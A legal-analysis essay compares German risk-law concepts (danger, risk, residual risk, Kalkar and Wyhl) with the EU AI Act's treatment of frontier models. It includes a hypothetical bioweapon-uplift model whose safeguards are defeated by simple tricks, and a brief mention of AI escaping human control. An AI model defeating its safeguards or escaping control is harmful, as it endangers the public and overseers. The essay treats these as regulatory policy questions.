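The older scheme of danger, risk and residual risk separates its three levels by probability, but Lepsius finds no workable line between danger and risk. In practice, lawyers speak of danger if the law requires strict prevention and of risk if it requires only reduction. The label therefore cannot explain why the law requires one or the other, because lawyers derive the label from that requirement.

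Dietrich Murswiek had defined risk differently in 1985, as any possibility of harm. A draft environmental code of 1990 followed this approach but left out possibilities that practical reason excludes. Danger became a type of risk, one no longer acceptable given its probability and the possible extent of the harm. That leaves two levels of risk, those people must accept and those they need not. Lepsius regards the Genetic Engineering Act as the statute that adopted this approach, and reports that the approach prevailed in German legal writing during the 1990s.

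A third view defines risk by missing knowledge. Köck, drawing on Di Fabio, explains that averting a danger requires a causal model, confirmed by experience, for estimating how likely harm is. Risk law can start from a possible causal connection, without such a model.

If a laboratory creates an organism with a trait that no known organism has, a lawyer who uses three levels has to ask how probable harm is, and nobody can answer. Under Murswiek's approach, the lawyer asks directly whether society should accept the possibility of harm. Under the third view, the problem is a lack of knowledge, which suggests finding out more before going further. This view is the most useful of the three for new technologies, although it leaves open how much ignorance is tolerable.

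Lepsius argues that the choice also affects the courts, because judges have no legal standard left to apply once the law is directed at possible rather than probable harm. In his view, their retreat in Wyhl was a consequence. European law has meanwhile moved back towards probability, for instance in its general food regulation of 2002. Lepsius saw this as a challenge to the distinctions German lawyers had worked out.

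### Does precaution have a limit?

If a possible harm is enough to justify a restriction, authorities can restrict almost anything. The constitutional lawyer Fritz Ossenbühl warned in 1986 against giving them an unlimited mandate for precaution "into the blue". Van den Daele (2005), in *Wie geht die Gesellschaft mit Risiken um*, develops this concern by distinguishing precaution as a legal rule from its use as a political tool.

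As a legal rule, it has limits. Van den Daele illustrates them with a 2001 judgment from Mannheim about a nanopowder factory. A neighbour argued that such tiny particles might have entirely new effects. The judges compared the particles with diesel soot, which also contains nanoparticles, found that the factory would add at most 1 per cent of the limit value for soot, and dismissed the claim. The case concerned danger rather than precaution, but van den Daele argues that in both, someone must first show by evidence or theory how harm could come about, and the law must treat comparable risks alike.

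A full reversal of the burden of proof would break with this logic. Applicants cannot prove the absence of risks that nobody can yet recognise, so no new technology could ever be allowed. Scherzberg instead proposes a division of labour. The authority has to support the hypothesis of a particular harm with well-founded signs, and the company then has to refute it. This gives both sides a reason to do research, whereas demanding complete proof of safety discourages companies from studying unfamiliar substances at all.

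Van den Daele's example of the political lever is genetically modified crops. About two decades of studies had found no difference in risk between these crops and conventionally bred plants, and the open questions applied to both. Yet from 1998 European governments blocked new approvals in the name of precaution. In van den Daele's view, they were responding to public dislike of the technology, and it would have been more honest to call this political planning.

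An elected legislature has more room than an authority to act on uncertain risks. Van den Daele notes that in 2002 the Constitutional Court left it to the legislature whether to take precautions "into the blue", provided it respects competing interests. On 24 November 2010 the court upheld rules in the Genetic Engineering Act that put fields with modified crops on a public register and made growers liable for contaminating their neighbours' harvests (BVerfGE 128, 1). The state of Saxony-Anhalt had challenged the rules. The court held that, because science had not settled the long-term effects of gene technology, the legislature had a special duty of care, and that it could assess the risk itself without empirical proof that modified organisms are harmful. The judges stressed that such organisms are hard or impossible to recall once they have spread, and that the constitution protects the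 natural foundations of life for future generations too.

The judgment gives parliament wide freedom to act early, but the rules at issue, on registration, care and liability, still allowed farmers to grow the crops. It does not establish that a complete ban would be upheld on the same evidence.

Köck and Scherzberg look for the limit in procedure and time. Köck argues that under uncertainty an authority can hardly tell in advance whether a measure is proportionate, so it has to keep the measure under review and correct it as knowledge grows. For this purpose, some permits under German risk law expire, others let the authority change the conditions later, and the Genetic Engineering Act requires operators to keep their safety measures up to date themselves. A company can rely on such a permit less than on an ordinary building permit, which Scherzberg considers fair because the company's activity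 affects others.

These tools limit how long a mistake lasts, but they do not set the minimum grounds for imposing a restriction, so they can only supplement the requirement of a well-founded suspicion. They also work only if someone enforces them. European law already had an approval procedure for genetically modified crops when governments began to block it, and van den Daele reports that the Commission and the companies usually did not go to court.

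## Applying the doctrine to advanced AI, 2021 to 2026

A few searches in late 2026 found no work that explicitly applies German risk administration law to frontier AI. Any account of how Kalkar or Wyhl would apply to a frontier model is therefore an inference from older law. German scholars have addressed closely related questions in a proposal for high-risk AI products and a study comparing EU digital law with the German concepts of risk.

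### A deposit before market entry

The international lawyer Silja Vöneky (spelled Voeneky in English) and the mathematician Thorsten Schmidt proposed that a company selling a high-risk AI product pay money into a fund before the product enters the market, as security for damage it may cause. They presented the proposal in German in *Adaptive KI-Regulierung* (Schmidt and Vöneky 2021) and in English in *Fostering the Common Good* (Voeneky and Schmidt 2022).

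They want to fill a gap between licensing and liability. A licensing authority may check a product poorly, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. Liability applies only after the damage, and a company can escape part of it through a settlement or bankruptcy, as the American opioid cases showed. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act contained neither a licensing procedure nor relevant liability rules, so it set a lower threshold for high-risk AI than EU law sets for medicines and vaccines. They think insurance would not close the gap because insurers lack data on new products and can hardly cover improbable catastrophes.

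A commission of independent experts would describe possible accidents, estimate their likelihood and cost, and set the deposit, taking the company's finances into account. The company would also need an approved way of testing the product, and would have to collect data on its effects after launch. The experts would review the deposit regularly, perhaps every year. If the product caused no damage within a reasonable time, for instance five to ten years, the company would get its money back. Each company's deposit would pay only for damage from its own products, and the company would have to pay any excess itself.

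The sum is meant to correct a flaw in the company's incentives. Suppose a company with assets of 100 million euros wants to sell a product that has a 1 per cent chance of causing 2.1 billion euros of damage. In the bad case it loses its 100 million, and victims and the public bear the other 2 billion. If the damage were 20 billion, the company would lose no more than before, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Voeneky and Schmidt therefore calculate the deposit as

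deposit = (g ÷ c) × P × ES

where P is the probability that the company goes bankrupt and ES is its average loss beyond its assets if it does. The factor g is the cost to society of each euro of uncovered loss, and c is the value to the company of each euro it could otherwise spend at the start. If g and c are equal, the deposit in the example is 0.01 × 2 billion, or 20 million euros.

That sum would pay for 1 per cent of the damage the company could not cover. Under the formula, the company pays the *expected* cost of a disaster, but this does not put enough into the fund to cover an actual one unless g is about a hundred times c. Voeneky and Schmidt nevertheless expect the deposits to ensure compensation for all damage. The refund also weakens the incentive, since a company sure of its product expects to get the money back.

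The formula also needs probabilities. When two experts disagree, Voeneky and Schmidt would give more weight to the one whose past estimates have varied less. This works for car accidents, but nobody has a record of estimating the probability of AI catastrophes. For such cases, they refer to mathematical methods that do not require a single probability.

The scheme is weakest for harms that no fund could cover. Voeneky and Schmidt discuss AI that surpasses humans and cannot be controlled, and concede that the potential losses are "clearly beyond any scale". Money cannot compensate the dead, and a deposit will not deter a company that hopes for equally unlimited gains. The duty to pay also begins only at market entry, so it would not apply to a model that causes harm during testing.

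Under the Atomic Energy Act, operators need liability cover in addition to the necessary precautions. Voeneky and Schmidt also present their deposit as a supplement, but they suggest that a society that badly needs a product could lower its licensing threshold if the deposit covers the damage. The Kalkar decision does not allow this exchange where lives are at stake, because compensation does not make a death less likely.

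### Two meanings of residual risk

The European Union's AI Act (*Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This is close to the engineers' concept, and it works well when somebody can estimate the probability. In Wyhl, the judges also counted harms whose causes science could neither confirm nor rule out. A provider who follows the AI Act's definition may be tempted to record such a harm as improbable because nobody has shown it to be probable.

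Most of the Act regulates AI systems according to their use. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, and high-risk uses such as marking exams, sorting job applications and assisting surgeons. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify its risks and take measures against them. Under Article 9(5), the residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

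Under the AI Act, residual risk means whatever risk is left after the provider's measures. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes it as the potential for harm that remains after appropriate treatment of the risk. In German nuclear law, only harm beyond the threshold of practical reason counts as residual risk, so the term already implies that the risk is legally acceptable. If a surgical robot still has a 1 in 100 chance of seriously injuring a patient after the manufacturer has done everything it can, that chance is the residual risk under the AI Act, and somebody must judge whether it is acceptable. It is too high to count as residual risk in the Kalkar sense.

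The provider makes this judgment first. For many high-risk systems it also certifies its own compliance, and a public authority may review the judgment only after the product is on sale. This division of roles is common in safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of safety cases for frontier AI, notes that the "risk owner" decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In nuclear law, by contrast, the state sets the limit of acceptable risk, though the operator may propose one.

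How far providers must reduce risks was disputed before the Act was final. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) criticised the Commission's draft for requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which they considered unworkable if read narrowly. They preferred the European Parliament's version, which considered reasonableness and weighed costs and benefits. The final text requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. The same dispute arose earlier over whether nuclear operators could plead cost, and the word "acceptable" does not settle it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that such judgments depend on values, so regulators should guide them or take part in them, and the people affected should have a say.

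### Frontier models without a licence

Article 9 does not apply to a frontier model as such, because a general-purpose model has no single use by which to classify it. The Act covers these models in a separate chapter, where Article 51 sets out which of them have systemic risk, defined as a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and a provider may argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

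A common rule of thumb estimates that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations and exceed the threshold. A model with half as many parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would stay below it, even if special training had made it better at designing viruses. The threshold helps the Commission identify which models to examine, but it does not set a limit on acceptable exposure as the dose limits in radiation law do.

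Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, including by simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. It sets no level of risk at which the provider must stop. The Commission's voluntary code of practice lets providers define their own criteria for acceptable risk and commits them to go ahead only if the model meets those criteria.

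The provider must notify the Commission but does not have to wait for permission. In the United States, Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also mentions a regulator's veto or permission as one possible consequence when a model exceeds a set level of risk.

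*Digitales Risiko* (Klaus 2025) treats the absence of a licensing requirement as a general feature of EU digital law. The book covers the AI Act, the data protection regulation and the Digital Services Act. Overall, it finds a "rejection" of prior approval by an authority, with organisational duties in place of substantive standards. Klaus criticises contradictions in how this law handles high risks, given the state's duty to protect, and sees the delegation of decisions as a challenge for democracy. In response, Klaus proposes more coherence, transparency and democratic participation.

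The AI Act lets the Commission intervene only after a model's release. Di Fabio thought lawyers had overrated the difference between later intervention and a decision before release, and the Act gives this view some support. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can demand countermeasures and, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This threshold is close to the "well-founded suspicion" of medicines law. Medicines can be returned, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. For these models, the Commission's later powers are a poor substitute for a decision before release, much as they would be for modified organisms that have spread.

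### The Act in December 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, was signed on 8 July and, according to the law firm Cobalt, entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, sets out the new dates. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules, including Article 9(5), do not bind anyone yet. They will apply to uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

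Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. In Kalkar, the judges accepted open wording partly because they expected ordinances and practice to fill in the details, but for frontier models that work has barely started.

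Other critics think the Act is too strict. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment only provided more time.

The German implementing law came into force on 29 July 2026. According to Schäfer's *Bundesnetzagentur*, it gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which is supposed to promote AI innovation as well as supervise it. Kersten's warning about a state too close to the technology it regulates applies here. But the agency matters little for frontier models, because the EU AI Act reserves their supervision to the Commission.

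### A model that might help make biological weapons

Germany could hardly introduce a licensing rule for frontier models alone, because the AI Act is meant to stop member states from adding their own restrictions on marketing AI. Suppose instead that the EU had such a rule, with the wording of section 7(2) no. 3 of the Atomic Energy Act, and applied it as the German courts do. A company applies to release a new model, and the authority wants to know whether the model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

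In one version of the case, tests show that it would. Novices who use the model complete the critical steps with harmless substitutes, and simple tricks defeat its safeguards. Harm still depends on a user wanting to kill, but if one in 50 million does, a model with 100 million users has two such people. With so many lives at stake, this is a danger. The company could not object that somebody else would be committing the crime. Nuclear operators have to guard against sabotage, and in 2008 the Federal Administrative Court held that neighbours of a nuclear waste store at Brunsbüttel could demand protection against terrorist attacks.

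In another version, the model answers laboratory questions better than most biologists, but experts disagree about whether a novice could turn its answers into a weapon, and nobody has tested this. The authority cannot forecast harm, so this is a risk. If a further trial could settle the question, police lawyers would call this a suspected danger, and the authority could at most order the trial.

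Finally, the developer may have removed the relevant material from the training data, and outside biologists who spend months trying to get help from the model with its safeguards switched off may do no better than people with a search engine. In that case, the authority may treat the harm as practically excluded. The remaining risk is a residual risk in the sense of Kalkar, though the authority would have to reassess it if a new method of extracting knowledge from the model emerged.

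| Help with a biological weapon | Level | Under the nuclear standard | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | Danger | The authority refuses the licence | The provider must reduce the risk; the Commission may restrict or recall the model |
| Not excluded | Risk | The authority refuses until precautions practically exclude the harm | The provider may release the model if it judges its measures sufficient; the Commission may evaluate it |
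| Practically excluded | Residual risk | The authority may grant the licence | The provider may release the model and must report serious incidents |

The two regimes differ most in the middle row. The nuclear standard keeps a model off the market when too little is known about it, whereas the AI Act allows its sale while people are still investigating.

### Refusal, or a burden for everyone?

Each side of this dispute can cite Kalkar. Its requirement that harm be practically excluded suggests that approval should be refused whenever scientists cannot rule out harm to that standard. A developer could answer that ignorance about frontier AI is part of the uncertainty that everyone must bear under the same judgment.

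The developer's answer leaves out the requirement. Citizens have to bear doubt only if it remains after competent people have examined a possible harm and found it practically excluded, which does not cover doubt about whether anyone can make that finding. The Wyhl judgment confirms this, because under it an unresolved causal link counts against the licence.

The CERN case limits this, because someone must still explain coherently how the catastrophe could come about. That is easy for biological weapons, since the pathogens exist and the steps to a weapon are partly known. Explaining how AI systems could escape human control is harder. Klaus recounts how Geoffrey Hinton and other well-known researchers called in 2023 for treating the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority, while the linguist Emily Bender dismissed the fear of malicious AI as nonsense. Under Wyhl, an authority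 would have to consider the whole range of serious opinion. It could hardly call the harm practically excluded while a substantial group of leading researchers disagrees, and a court would probably accept a refusal.

But all this presupposes a licensing statute. In Kalkar, the Constitutional Court interpreted a law in which parliament had already forbidden unlicensed reactors, and no such law exists for AI models. Courts could derive a ban from the constitution alone only by reasoning as the Kassel judges did about gene technology, and the criticism of their order applies here too. The duty to protect might oblige lawmakers to do more than they have done. Yet the Constitutional Court usually intervenes only if lawmakers have done nothing or their measures are obviously inadequate, which would be difficult to show with Articles 51 and 55 in force.

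### Is a model like a reactor?

Nuclear law is a bad guide to licensing AI models. A reactor stays where the authority inspected it, but developers update models constantly, and users retrain them, connect them to other software and copy them. A licence may therefore describe a model that no longer exists a month later. Medicines and gene technology law are better guides because they use provisional licences, staged releases and duties to report new findings. These tools would suit a model that runs only on its developer's computers, since the developer can change it or switch it off. Once a model is public, later conditions have little effect, so the risks have to be addressed in the decision on whether to release its weights.

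A more serious difficulty is that the developer often knows far more about its model than any authority does. A licensing requirement helps somewhat by making the applicant produce the evidence. But judges have reason to defer to an authority, as in Wyhl, only if it can assess the science for itself. If the main experiments take place inside one company, outside scientists cannot repeat or dispute them, and judges have less reason to defer to an authority that merely passes on the company's results. Voeneky and Schmidt's independent commission would be useful even without the fund, provided it can run its own tests.

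The harm may also originate abroad. The farmer at Kalkar lived a kilometre from the reactor, but a criminal in one country can use a model from a second to attack people in a third. The AI Act covers foreign providers who sell in the EU, but if the EU refused a model that remained available elsewhere, Europeans would lose its benefits and keep much of the risk. The Constitutional Court rejected a similar argument in its 2021 climate order, holding that Germany cannot escape its responsibility by pointing to other countries' emissions. The court's reasoning is only partly convincing for AI, because each tonne of carbon dioxide saved helps a little, while one unregulated model may be enough for an attack. Voeneky and Schmidt note that lawyers still dispute whether states must regulate what their companies do abroad; Voeneky holds that they must. People from Bangladesh and Nepal also brought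 complaints in the climate case, and the court left open whether Germany's duty to protect extends to them.

Probability is the wrong measure for many of the harms in the AI Act. If a recruitment program wrongly rejects 1 per cent of applicants because of their sex and 50,000 people apply, it will discriminate against about 500 of them. These violations are practically certain and only the victims' identities are unknown, so in the terms of Kalkar they are residual damage, not a small residual risk that everyone must bear. The nuclear standard therefore suits a narrower group of cases, in which a frontier model might kill many people and nobody can say how likely that is. For discrimination and privacy, the ordinary law of basic rights already requires interferences to be justified, and applying it does not require a forecast of accidents.
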